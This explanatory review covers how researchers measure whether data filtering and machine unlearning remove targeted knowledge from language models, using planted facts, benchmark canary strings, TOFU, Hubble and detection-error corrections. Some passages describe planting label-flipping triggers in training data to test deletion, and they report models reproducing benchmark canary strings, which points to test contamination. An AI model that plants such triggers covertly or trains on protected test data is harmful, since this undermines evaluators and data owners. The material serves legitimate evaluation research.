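Shilov and colleagues controlled the missed share themselves in their experiment with children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a chosen percentage of the Spanish text unlabelled, as a filter with that miss rate would. They found that filtering quickly lost its benefit, and they also worked out how to express a model's knowledge of Spanish as an amount of text. They trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and recorded how well each predicted Spanish. The resulting curve shows how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach a given level.

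They used the curve to evaluate selective gradient masking, an alternative to filtering. Text labelled as Spanish can change only a small reserved part of the model, which the developer erases after training. Unlabelled Spanish text can change any part, but in practice it mostly changes the reserved part too. With 20 percent of the Spanish unlabelled, or 144 million tokens, the final model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The unlabelled text therefore had about the same lasting effect as ordinary training on 0.7 percent of it. For a data filter the figure is 100 percent by definition, because text that gets through trains the model normally.

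This curve comes closer than a benchmark score to measuring how much text got through. But drawing it requires training several models on known amounts of target text, so that text must be labeled correctly. Using the curve also assumes that models learn as much from the missed text as from the text used to draw it. That assumption was reasonable for simple stories, but a filter for hazardous biology might miss mainly unusual documents.

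In the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues removed the articles that Wikipedia's own classifier labelled as biology, which made up 3.7 percent of the text. When they also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science, the model became worse at predicting biology articles. It must have learned some biology from articles with other labels, but the experiment doesn't show how many of those articles contained it. The models had at most 254 million parameters, too few for a meaningful WMDP score, so the results show how well they predict text, not what questions they can answer.

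Rathi and Radford made their token filter less accurate by switching some of its labels at random. Switching 5 percent of the labels raises the error rate from 11 percent to about 15 percent, rather than 16, because a few of the switches correct existing mistakes. Even small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective, though further errors mattered less once there were many. They could compensate for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold and then training a larger model on the remaining text. Lowering the threshold removes more of the target text but also more harmless text.

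Random errors are a mild test because they leave some filtering in place for every topic. A real filter might miss a small topic almost completely, and its average recall would hardly change. *DETER* (2026), another study that uses medicine as a stand-in, lists missed subdomains among its unresolved problems. The effect of model size is also uncertain. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but they warn that much larger models might learn dangerous abilities from the few samples that slip through.

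### Benchmark canary strings

None of these studies planted marked documents to see whether a filter would catch them. The closest equivalent on the public web is a string of characters introduced in 2022 with BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models. The string is in the BIG-bench files so that developers can recognize them and leave them out of training. Other benchmarks later added their own strings, many of which contain the original.

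Several models have learned these strings anyway. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the more recent Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. An earlier post by the same author, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, reports that Gemini 3 Pro reliably reproduces the BIG-bench string and concludes that Google probably trained it on a broad set of benchmark data.

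Google has a different explanation. Dave Orr confirmed that the company chooses not to filter by canary string and uses other methods to keep benchmarks out. A commenter on the later post, who has direct knowledge of Gemini, says that Google searches for the text of the benchmark questions, with or without the string. The commenter considers this stronger than filtering by string, though not perfect. The post argues that it is weaker, because it would miss benchmarks that Google didn't think to exclude but a search for the string would catch.

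If Google never removed documents for containing the string, its survival in Gemini doesn't show that Google's filter failed. Claude Opus 4.5 is a less clear case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model mentions deduplication and classification among the company's data-cleaning methods. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, Anthropic's public statements often imply that it filters by canary string, but don't explain how this string got through.

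A model can also reproduce the string without having seen the benchmark, because it could have learned the string from blog posts about AI testing. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by AI agents, published its token in a public code repository and attached it to every question in a private set. A model that reproduces the token may have been trained only on the repository. The token indicates that the private questions leaked only if the model's developers never had access to the repository.

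A model's failure to reproduce a string does not prove that its training corpus was clean. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) explains that such checks require either access to the training data or an assumption about what models memorize, and that recent work has shown this assumption is fragile.

People outside the companies also can't estimate recall from the strings, because they don't know how many documents with the BIG-bench string were in the original data or how many the filters removed. If a model reproduces the string, some copies got through, but they could be 1 percent of the total or all of it. If a developer does filter by the string, the mark itself causes the removal. The filter could then remove every marked copy of a benchmark but no unmarked ones, and a count of the marked copies would suggest perfect recall.

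### Invented facts in a shrinking dataset

One small experiment did plant facts in training data before filtering it. In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) developed a score for finding machine-generated text in training data. To test it, they wrote eight facts about fictional entities and mixed them with other clean text and a large amount of repetitive or machine-generated text, for a total of 37 small pieces. They removed the highest-scoring pieces, up to 75 percent of the total, trained a small language model on the rest, and checked how many of the eight facts it could reproduce exactly.

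With nothing removed, the model reproduced all eight facts when the unwanted text was repetitive and seven when it was machine-generated. These numbers didn't change until the researchers had removed more than 60 percent of the pieces. At 75 percent, almost all the unwanted text was gone, and filtering by score had begun to remove documents containing the facts. Six of these documents remained in one version of the experiment and five in the other, and the model reproduced six and five facts respectively.

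In this case the number of facts the model had learned matched the number of documents that survived, but the design made this likely. Every model was trained for 40 steps regardless of how much text was left, so each remaining fact was repeated often enough for the model to memorize it. That wouldn't happen with a fact that appears once in a large corpus. Eight facts are also too few for a precise estimate. If six of eight survive, the 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying survival rate is 35 to 97 percent.

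Myakala and colleagues put their facts in text they wanted to keep, so the lost facts measured how much useful material the filter removed by mistake. Canaries in a target domain would instead have to measure how much unwanted material the filter missed.

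## What have planted facts and triggers shown about unlearning?

It is hard to check whether unlearning has worked on real data, because there is rarely a retrained model to compare with and the same facts may appear in other texts that stayed in the training data. Planted items make the check much easier because the tester knows where every copy is. After successful unlearning, the model should respond to a planted item as it does to similar items held back from training, or as a reference model trained on neither would.

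### Removing inserted telephone numbers

An early experiment of this kind, in Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues' *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021), used the exposure score. They trained a text generator with 3.3 million parameters on a copy of *Alice in Wonderland* into which they had repeatedly inserted a sentence where Alice gives her telephone number. The numbers they used were 5 to 20 digits long. After training, the inserted number was the model's most likely completion of the sentence.

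To remove a number, they replaced its digits in the training text with a phrase from the book, such as "into the garden". They calculated how this change would shift the model's parameters and applied the shift directly, without retraining. For comparison, they fine-tuned the original model on the corrected text for one pass. The table shows the average exposure of the inserted numbers.

| Digits | Before unlearning | After fine-tuning | After the direct update |
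|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43 | 39 | 0 |
| 10 | 70 | 31 | 0 |
| 15 | 109 | 50 | 0 |
| 20 | 99 | 57 | 0 |

Fine-tuning on corrected text left much of the memorization in place, and its effect varied widely between runs. The direct update brought exposure below 0.001 in every case, and the model then completed the sentence with different wording in the novel's style.

There are only 100,000 five-digit numbers, so a plain ranking could not give an exposure above 16.6. The higher scores probably come from a curve fitted to a sample of candidates, which can exceed that limit.

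The zeros are also too low, because a number that wasn't in the training data should have a median exposure of about 1. An exposure of zero means that the number ranks last, so the updated model assigned it a lower probability than almost any other number. Warnecke and colleagues tried three replacement phrases for each number and reported the lowest exposure, which makes low scores more likely. They also list the retrained model's exposure as zero because its data no longer contained the number, but that score should be around 1 too. The update made the numbers practically impossible to extract, but it didn't produce a model equivalent to one trained without them.

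### A trigger as a test of deletion

Someone who asks a company to delete their data usually can't see whether the company's model still depends on it. In *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Sommer, Song and colleagues (2020) proposed that users plant private triggers in their own data before handing it over. In one experiment, the data were news articles that a model had to sort into four topics. Each participating user chose four words, used them to replace four of the last 15 words in half of their articles, and labelled those articles with a randomly chosen topic. A model trained on these articles learns to give that topic when an article contains the user's words.

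The test of deletion then works as follows.

1. While the company is still using the data, the user enters new articles containing the trigger and notes how often the model gives the planted topic. This rate is $p$.
2. The user estimates how often the model would give that topic if it had never seen the trigger. This rate is $q$, and the user can measure it before handing over the data, or afterwards with a different random trigger.
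3. The user asks the company to delete the data.
4. The user enters $n$ articles with the trigger and counts how many receive the planted topic.
5. If the count reaches a threshold $c$, the user concludes that the company kept the data.

The starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is that the company deleted the data. The test can go wrong by accusing a company that did so, which has probability $\alpha$, or by clearing a company that did not, which has probability $\beta$. If each answer is independent, both follow from the binomial distribution:

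$$\alpha = \sum_{k=c}^{n}\binom{n}{k}q^k(1-q)^{n-k}, \qquad \beta = \sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

A higher threshold makes false accusations rarer but misses more companies that kept the data. The user needs more test samples to reduce both errors. Sommer and colleagues illustrate the test with a trigger that works 80 percent of the time if the company kept the data and 10 percent of the time if it did not. For those rates, the table gives the lowest threshold that keeps false accusations below 0.1 percent.

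| Test samples | Threshold | False accusation ($\alpha$) | Wrongly cleared ($\beta$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 10 | 6 | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| 20 | 8 | 0.04% | 0.0015% |
| 30 | 10 | 0.05% | 0.0000005% |

In the news experiment, where 5 percent of users planted triggers, the model gave the planted topic 95.6 percent of the time if it had trained on the user's articles and 26.5 percent if it had not. With four topics, chance would give about 25 percent. Sommer and colleagues calculated that a test using 30 samples would wrongly clear a company about once in 150 billion cases. The error rate was even lower in four image experiments, where it stayed below one in 20,000 when the company used a defense against triggers.

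These figures use average rates, but triggers work better for some users than for others. After accounting for this, the researchers estimated that a single user in the news experiment had an 8.1 percent chance of wrongly clearing the company, compared with 0.04 percent for three users who pooled their results. A few users' triggers also succeeded often in a model that had never trained on their data. The researchers suspect that someone else had planted a similar trigger with the same label. Such a user would wrongly accuse the company, and testing more samples would only make the user more confident.

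The experiments used no unlearning method. The model had never been trained on the "deleted" users' data, so the results show that the test can distinguish training on all of a user's data from training on none of it. Sommer and colleagues suggest that companies could also use the test to evaluate unlearning, where the outcome may lie between the two. Suppose unlearning reduced the success rate in the example above from 80 to 30 percent, still three times the rate for a trigger the model had never seen. With 30 samples and a threshold of 10, the model would pass the test 59 percent of the time. A developer would therefore learn more about how much remains from the success rate than from whether the model passes.

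### TOFU's invented authors

*TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) was the first widely used test for removing planted facts, as opposed to the planted behaviors that triggers test. To build it, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. In a trial version with 50 authors, GPT-4 chose the details itself, and the invented authors were too similar. Most were born between 1970 and 1980, and their book titles kept repeating words such as "echoes" and "whispers". A model could guess such details without having learned them, so the researchers set each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance and took words for the titles from real books.

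The researchers fine-tuned two existing models on all 4,000 questions and answers. They then used four unlearning methods to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. To make the reference model, they fine-tuned the same starting model on only the questions and answers about the remaining authors.

For each question about a forgotten author, they calculated what they call the truth ratio:

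$$R = \frac{\text{average probability of five wrong answers}}{\text{probability of a reworded correct answer}}.$$

Maini and colleagues adjusted the probabilities for length. A low ratio means that the model still gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. They reworded the correct answer so that the score wouldn't depend on the exact sentence in the training data. They then compared the ratios from the unlearned model with those from the reference model, using a standard statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. The p-value of this test is their measure of forgetting. A value below 0.05 means that the unlearned model still differs detectably from one that was never trained on facts about the authors.

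No method got above 0.05 when the models had to forget two authors. Some methods did with 10 or 20 authors, but by then the models were unusable and often produced gibberish.

A p-value doesn't measure how many facts survived, and it depends on the number of questions. With the 40 questions about two authors, the test finds a difference only if the cumulative distributions of the two sets of ratios are at least 30 percentage points apart somewhere, compared with 10 points for the 400 questions about 20 authors. A method could therefore leave considerably more knowledge in the model and still pass when the forget set is small.

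Scores based on wording have a different problem, because a model can match part of an answer it has never seen. Before training on TOFU, one of the models scored 0.36 out of 1 for overlap with the correct answers, compared with 0.98 afterwards. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) gives an example from after unlearning. The paper's method made a model forget that an author's father was a florist and the mother a game developer. The model still predicted six of the nine tokens in the answer, since words such as "was" and "a" are easy to guess. Someone relying on the resulting score of 0.67 would conclude that the model had kept most of this fact.

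Maini and colleagues also found that forgetting some authors damaged what the models knew about others. In one case with ten authors to forget, the model lost more of the knowledge that was closer to the forget set. Performance dropped sharply on the remaining invented authors, dropped less on real ones, and hardly changed on general facts.

TOFU is still in use. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models, and *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) used it to compare six methods. However, TOFU's facts enter the model through fine-tuning, and most of a language model's knowledge comes from pretraining.

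### Hubble's three groups

Hubble's texts were part of the pretraining data, which makes its models a more realistic test. Wei and colleagues tried three unlearning methods on the model with 8 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens of training text. They used passages from less popular books and the biographies of invented people, and divided each collection into three groups:

- The forget group was half of the texts that appeared 256 times in the training data. The methods had to remove these.
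- The keep group was the other half of the texts that appeared 256 times. The model was supposed to remember these.
- The unseen group was the texts that never appeared in the training data.

Hubble's random assignment makes the groups comparable. After perfect unlearning, the model would perform on the forget group as well as the standard Hubble model, which was never trained on any of the texts, and its performance on the other two groups would be unchanged.

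One of the methods was RMU, which Li and colleagues had introduced together with WMDP. It pushes the model's internal activity on the forget texts towards a fixed random pattern. Representation Rerouting also changes internal activity, moving it away from its original direction. SatImp makes the forget texts less probable and gives some tokens more weight than others. All three also need texts on which the model should stay the same, and the researchers used Wikipedia articles. They ran each method with a range of settings. For the books, they measured the probability the model assigned to each passage. For the biographies, they gave the model the beginning of each one and had it choose the next detail from a list.

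None of the methods reached the target, though SatImp came closest. All of them made the model worse on the forget group, but also on the keep and unseen groups, moving it towards the standard model on all three. Wei and colleagues then used the keep group itself as the text to preserve, which should have made the task easier. The pattern was much the same, and RMU and Representation Rerouting did worse than before.

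Counting only the surviving facts in the forget group would miss this. Suppose a model picks the right detail for 95 percent of people in the forget group and 30 percent in the unseen group before unlearning, and 15 percent in both afterwards. The model now does no better on the forget group than on people it has never seen, so it seems to have kept nothing specific about them. But it has also become much worse at guessing such details in general, and part of the drop from 95 percent reflects that damage. If unlearning has made the model bad at answering this kind of question, the planted facts may look gone while the model still stores some of them.

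*SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes three of Hubble's creators, has since reported better results on the forget group. Their method lowers the probability of only the least predictable words in a text, such as names and dates. They had the model continue the planted biographies and scored how closely its wording matched the original. The score fell from 1.00 before unlearning to 0.113 afterwards, almost the same as the 0.119 for the model that had never seen the biographies. The other methods they tested left scores between 0.39 and 0.99, with RMU at 0.85.

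This shows that a method can reduce a model's recall of planted texts to that of a model that never saw them, at least on a test of exact wording. It doesn't show whether the method spares similar texts. Hu and colleagues measured side effects on Hubble with MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, and did not report results for the keep group. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) suggests that MMLU can miss such damage. On the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP, unlearning severely damaged harmless knowledge close to the target while MMLU scores looked largely stable. Scores on the target questions also did not meaningfully distinguish the methods.

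### Planted markers among other checks

Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, reviewed ways to check whether a model has unlearned something. They separate checks of a model's behavior, which include planted markers, from checks of its parameters or training records. The table compares planted markers with four alternatives, following the survey's ratings.

| Check | Formal guarantee | Possible without access to the parameters | Works for single items | Needs planted data |
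|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted markers | No | Mostly | Sometimes | Yes |
| Membership inference | No | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Time needed to relearn the data | No | Yes | No | No |
| Proof based on differential privacy | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Replaying the training records | Yes | No | Yes | No |

A proof based on differential privacy bounds how far the unlearned model can differ from one trained without the data, but such proofs usually rest on mathematical assumptions that large neural networks don't meet. Replaying the training records checks that no logged step used the deleted data, but this takes a lot of computing and storage, and a dishonest company can forge the records. Xue and colleagues find that developers of large language models are mostly limited to checking behavior, usually without a retrained model to compare against. Held-back items can partly replace that comparison.

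The survey's main reservation about planted markers is that they may respond unreliably. A change in the model's design or data can stop a marker from working even though the model still retains the rest of the text. DuplexGuard, one system in the survey, uses a trigger that starts to work only once the model has unlearned the forget set. The tester therefore looks for a response to appear, instead of treating a missing response as proof of removal.

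WaterDrum, a watermarking method also described in the survey, adds a hidden statistical pattern to the training text that the owner can detect with a secret key. A model that learns from the text reproduces the pattern in its output, and the pattern should disappear after unlearning. Because the watermark is in the real text, the developer doesn't need to invent documents as a substitute for that text. But if the pattern lies in the choice of words, a model could lose it and still retain the facts.

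Random noise is an even more sensitive marker. Shkabrii and colleagues describe a 2025 test in which Martin Pawelczyk and coauthors injected noise into training examples. After unlearning, they checked whether the noise still correlated with the model's gradients, which show how the parameters would change in response to an example. Current methods could leave the altered examples detectable. In the 2026 comparison, only the researchers' own method, PINT, made the noise undetectable while keeping the model almost as capable as before. This kind of test can show that the data still influences the model, but an influence on gradients doesn't mean that anyone could extract a usable fact.

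A model can also pass one check and fail another. Xue and colleagues cite work in which this happened, and they point out that a company could report only the check its model passed.

### From planted items to a whole domain

The survey defines a check of unlearning as a yes-or-no answer about a model and a specified set of data, so even a perfect check covers only the data in that set. In TOFU and Hubble, the set was complete because the researchers had made it themselves. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right forget set is a major challenge in practice, and that TOFU doesn't test it. For a hazardous subject, the model may have learned the same facts from documents that the developer never collected for the set. Xue and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which a company deletes one person's record but a near-duplicate stays in the data.

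It therefore matters whether the planted facts are in the forget set. Suppose a model has learned 200 invented facts about beekeeping. The developer puts 100 of them in the forget set, along with many real texts on beekeeping, and leaves out the other 100. After unlearning, the model can still answer questions about 5 of the included facts and 60 of the omitted ones. The 5 percent is at best an estimate for real facts from the texts in the forget set, while 60 percent is more relevant to real facts that the developer never collected. If the developer had included all 200, about 10 would probably have survived, and the developer might have concluded that 95 percent of the subject was gone.

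Hubble's keep group stood in for the unlisted facts, and the model got worse on it under all three methods. In Hubble this was a failure, because the model was supposed to remember those texts. A developer who wants to remove a whole domain would welcome some of this spillover, as long as it spared harmless knowledge nearby. But unlearning some real facts about a dangerous subject may affect the others much less, because real facts come in many forms, while the biographies in Hubble's keep and forget groups followed the same template and had the same number of copies.

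## How often does a test misjudge whether a canary survived?

After filtering or unlearning, a tester has to decide whether the model still has each canary. The test can make two kinds of detection error. It can miss a survivor by counting a canary as gone when the model retains it, which lowers the measured survival rate. It can also give a false alarm by counting a canary as retained when the model doesn't have it, which raises the measured rate.

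Let $\pi$ be the true share of surviving canaries, $h$ the share of survivors that the test catches (its hit rate) and $f$ the share of the other canaries that it wrongly counts (its false-alarm rate). The measured survival rate $s$, and the correction that recovers $\pi$ from it, are

$$s = h\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi), \qquad \pi = \frac{s-f}{h-f}.$$

The usual correction for guessing is the special case where the test detects every surviving canary. The table shows what a tester would measure without correction.

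| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Measured if 50% survive | Measured if 10% survive | Measured if 1% survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 0% | 25% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 100% | 5% | 52.5% | 14.5% | 6.0% |
| 50% | 5% | 27.5% | 9.5% | 5.5% |

Missed survivors shrink the measured rate by the same factor at every survival rate. False alarms barely matter when half the canaries survive, but they make up most of the measured rate when almost none do. A developer whose filter or unlearning method worked well would be in the last column, where a false-alarm rate of 5 percent makes survival look five or six times as high as it is. The two errors can also nearly cancel out, as in the bottom row, where the test gives 9.5 percent when true survival is 10 percent.

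In the beekeeping example, the model answered correctly for 30 of 200 planted facts, or 15 percent. If the test detected only half of the surviving facts and had a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the corrected survival rate would be 22 percent, or about 44 facts.

### How many copies a test needs

The Hubble models show how the hit rate depends on the dose. Wei and colleagues used them to test membership inference by comparing inserted texts with held-back ones. They report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen inserted text scores higher than a randomly chosen held-back one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1.0 is perfect separation. The table gives their results for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, with each text scored using only the probability the model assigned to it.

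| Copies in the training data | Biographies | Passages from less popular books | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.538 | 0.539 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.652 | 0.556 | 0.628 |
| 16 | 0.897 | 0.732 | 0.857 |
| 64 | 1.0 | 0.996 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A more refined score, MinK%++, raised the result for biographies with one copy to only 0.571. At 64 and 256 copies, it did slightly worse than the simple score.

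A result near 0.5 could mean that the model kept almost nothing of a text that appeared once in training, or that it kept something the test is too weak to detect. Hubble's records can't distinguish between these explanations, because they show which texts went into the training data, not what the model retained.

The low scores for single copies are a particular problem when testing filters, because a filter reduces the number of copies. In the beekeeping example, each planted fact appeared in five documents and the filter missed 10 percent of the documents. If it missed each document independently, about 82 of the 200 facts would reach the model, about 66 of them in only one document, the dose at which Hubble's test was barely better than chance.

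Model size and corpus size also matter. Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies left a weaker trace in models trained on more text, and that larger models memorized texts from fewer copies. A hit rate measured on one model therefore doesn't carry over to another.

### How the comparison texts can create a signal

Ordinary sentences can be much harder to detect than Hubble's inserted texts. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, looked up how often sentences from six classic novels appeared in the published training data of two model families. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the AUC was 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies, 0.59 for those with 10 to 99, and 0.57 for those with 100 to 999. It reached 0.83 only for a set of 12 famous lines, which had a median of about 1,200 copies. The sentences were 10 to 16 words long and the model was smaller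 than Hubble's largest, which may explain part of the difference.

Nik Khah also shows how a test can seem to detect memory where there is none. The study made comparison sentences absent from the model's training data by changing one word in each original. The model preferred the original in over 90 percent of the pairs, but by about the same amount whether the original had appeared once or a hundred times. The preference therefore reflected the original author's better choice of word, not memory. When Nik Khah compared the famous lines with newly written prose in a different style, the AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.94, although the model and the famous lines were the same.

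A tester who compares canaries with texts from another source could make the same mistake. The tester can avoid it by comparing them with canaries randomly held out of the training data, like the Hubble texts that were inserted zero times.

### Canaries that are easier to detect

A developer can make the canaries easier to detect instead of improving the test. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* with 1,000 canaries, each an ordinary piece of text followed by one secret token. They fine-tuned ten models on conversations and set the test so that it wrongly flagged 1 percent of the canaries a model had not seen.

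The test detected 4.2 percent of the canaries inserted in the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B when the secret was a random token, and 49.6 percent when it was a new token that occurred nowhere else. A language model has a separate set of parameters for each token, and training changes them much more when the token occurs in the data. A model trained on the new token therefore responds to it very differently from one that wasn't.

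The higher hit rate makes a survival estimate far more stable. If a test of 200 canaries flags one more by chance, the measured rate rises by half a percentage point, and the correction divides that increase by $h - f$. The estimated survival rate then rises by 16 percentage points with the random tokens, where $h - f$ is $0.042 - 0.01$, but by only one point with the new tokens.

The improvement depended heavily on the model and the training method. In Llama-3.2-1B, random tokens had a hit rate of 44.2 percent, compared with 28.2 percent for new tokens. Raising the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, nearly doubled the hit rate for new tokens to 54.6 percent.

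The results above come from models trained to predict only the secret token. When Panda and colleagues trained the models to predict the whole text, as in pretraining, the hit rates for Qwen2.5-0.5B fell to 0.8 percent for random tokens and 13.2 percent for new tokens. A hit rate of 0.8 percent is below the false-alarm rate, so a survival rate calculated from it would be meaningless. Lengthening the secret from one random token to eight raised the hit rate in the smallest GPT-2 model from 4.4 to 24.8 percent.

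### When the tester doesn't know the hit rate

Factories face a similar problem when inspectors overlook some defects. In *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, Gadrich and Katriel (2017) explain that a factory can correct its count if it knows what share of defects an inspector finds. If it doesn't know this share and has only one inspector, it can't estimate the number of defects and the inspector's skill separately, however much data it collects.

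A measured canary survival rate of 15 percent could mean that 15 percent survived and the test detected all of them, or that 60 percent survived and the test detected a quarter of them.

Two independent tests can be used to estimate how many canaries survived, including those that both tests missed. If one test finds 30 surviving canaries, another finds 24, and 16 are on both lists, the Lincoln-Petersen formula gives $30 \times 24/16 = 45$ survivors. This calculation assumes that neither test has false alarms and that missing a canary on one test doesn't change the chance of missing it on the other. Two tests that both rely on the model's answers would miss many of the same canaries, because the model can retain a fact without revealing it in its answers, so the estimate would be too low.

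Gadrich and Katriel show that two inspectors are enough even if nobody can tell which defects both of them found. Their simpler estimate of the average number of defects per item is

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\bar r_1\,\bar r_2}{\mathrm{cov}(r_1, r_2)},$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the numbers that the two inspectors find in an item and the bars stand for averages. An item with many defects tends to produce high counts from both inspectors. How closely their counts rise and fall together therefore shows how much they are finding.

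This makthe estimates less precise. In simulations with 10 defects per item and inspectors who found 40 and 70 percent of them, the estimates from 100 items averaged 10.5, with a standard deviation of 2.5. With 500 items, the standard deviation fell to 1.0. The method also assumes that the number of defects per item follows a Poisson distribution, which canaries may not follow.

A developer testing an unlearning method can measure the hit rate more directly by running the test before unlearning, while the model still knows the canaries. But canaries that survive unlearning may leave a weaker trace than before. Their hit rate would then be lower than the measured one, and the corrected survival rate would still be too low.

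### How the question changes the answer

Whether a model seems to remember a text also depends on what the tester counts as remembering. Hubble's 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller dataset assigned a detectably higher probability to a Wikipedia passage when the training data contained four copies of it. A test of whether the model could reproduce the passage showed a difference only when there were at least 16 copies.

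A test's result can depend on the direction of the question as much as on the measure. Hubble's inserted texts include chats whose users each have a particular personality. When Wei and colleagues gave the models a username and asked them to pick from ten personality descriptions, accuracy was close to random guessing. When they instead gave a description and asked the models to pick from ten usernames, the best accuracy was 34 percent, for chats with 64 copies. A tester who tried only the first version would have concluded that the models had learned nothing about these users' personalities.

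In one case, researchers planted sentence puzzles as multiple-choice questions and later tested the model on the same puzzles in fill-in-the-blank form. The model did worse on them than on puzzles it had never seen, and its accuracy fell as the number of planted copies rose. Subtracting the score on unseen puzzles from the score on planted ones would give a negative survival rate, even though the planted text had clearly affected the model.

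In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) compared tests by how well they separate models that have the planted knowledge from models that don't. They trained 30 small models on data that included TOFU's facts about 20 invented authors, presented as biographies, questions or paraphrases, and another 30 on similar data without those facts. They then calculated an AUC for each test:

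- The overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, a score called ROUGE, had an AUC of 0.79.
- The probability of a reworded correct answer had an AUC of 0.71.
- Extraction Strength, which depends on how much of an answer the model needs to be given before it completes the rest correctly, had an AUC of 0.92.
- TOFU's truth ratio had an AUC of 0.95.

These figures describe how well the tests separate whole models, using scores from 400 questions each. Averaging over the questions reduces the effect of mistakes about single facts, so a test with an AUC of 0.95 could still misjudge many individual canaries.

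Dorna and colleagues also describe work by Jai Doshi and Asa Cooper Stickland in which simply rewording the questions raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models up to tenfold. They cite another case in which a model passed a check of unlearning but failed it after its parameters were stored with less precision. This step adds no information, so the model must have kept the knowledge. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) applies the same approach to models that process images as well as text, and also warns that tests can miss remaining knowledge.

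### Misreading a reasoning model

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so a tester can look for a canary in the reasoning, the answer or both. In *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) taught a 7-billion-parameter model about a set of 60 invented authors, with a distinctive sentence for each. Their test gives the model the first six words of a sentence and checks whether the response contains the whole sentence.

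They then applied unlearning of the authors only to the model's answers, not to its reasoning. Afterwards, the complete sentence appeared in 60 percent of the answers, down from 100 percent, but in 83 percent of the reasoning texts. A tester might take this gap as proof that the model retains hidden information about some of the authors it no longer writes about in its answers.

To check this interpretation, the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with a short sentence that didn't contain the canary, or with nothing, and let the model continue from there without changing its parameters. They repeated the experiment with a second model, trained the same way from a different random starting point. The table gives the share of answers that contained the complete canary sentence.

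| Text before the answer | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own reasoning | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| A short sentence without the canary | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0.98 |

The first model seems to have kept 12, 22 or 36 of the 60 canaries, depending on the text before the answer. The second model could complete every sentence, but the ordinary test would have missed about a third of them. The same change to the text before the answer lowered the score in one model and raised it in the other, so no fixed correction would work for both.

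The first model apparently went wrong because unlearning had taught it to break off its answers early. In 14 cases the canary appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in 12 of these the answer repeated the six words from the question and stopped. When the researchers supplied the correct words one at a time, the model's first choice for the next token was right at least 90 percent of the time. They don't treat this as proof that the model remembers the authors, because they didn't test it with the wrong author's name or a scrambled beginning.

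A fault in the scoring program caused a different error in the results for a model based on Llama. Unlearning had no measurable effect on this model, and every answer contained the complete canary. But in at least 60 percent of the responses, the program could not find the marker that closes the reasoning, so it treated the whole response as the answer and recorded the reasoning as empty. The reasoning scored 0.08, and the gap between reasoning and answers was −0.92, compared with +0.23 in the first model. If the program had treated the whole response as reasoning instead, the gap for the same text would have been +0.92.

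Unlearning also lowered the first model's accuracy on general questions from 72 to 47 percent. When asked for the largest mammal, the model gave the name of an invented author. A program that only searched responses for planted names would count this as a surviving fact, although the answer shows at most that the model retained the name.

### False matches

A tester also has to decide when an answer matches the planted fact. A strict rule misses correct answers in other words, and a loose one accepts answers that only resemble the right one. If the tester knows the precision of the matching (the share of counted survivors that are real) and its recall (the share of real survivors that it counts), then

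$$\text{true survivors} = \text{counted survivors} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}.$$

If a test counts 30 surviving canaries with a precision of 80 percent, 24 of them actually survived. If its recall is 60 percent, those 24 are among 40 that survived in total.

In the study of the Lean proof by Takamatsu and colleagues, false matches inflated the capture-recapture estimate by a factor of 1/precision, while recall cancelled out. Recall does affect a survival rate, which is the number of survivors found divided by the fixed number of canaries planted.

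The usual formula for a 95 percent interval would not have revealed the error. For the simpler of Takamatsu and colleagues' text searches, it gives 90,654 to 91,930, but the true number was 74,660. They therefore advise checking a random sample of matches to measure what share are correct. A developer could do the same with answers that a program has counted as surviving canaries.

Missed matches caused trouble in the same project. Volunteers were removing parts of the proof that nothing else used, and one of the researchers deleted eight after a search found no uses of them. The search had missed uses of six of them because it skipped names that followed a dot. The deletion broke the proof's files, and the researcher restored the six parts three minutes later.

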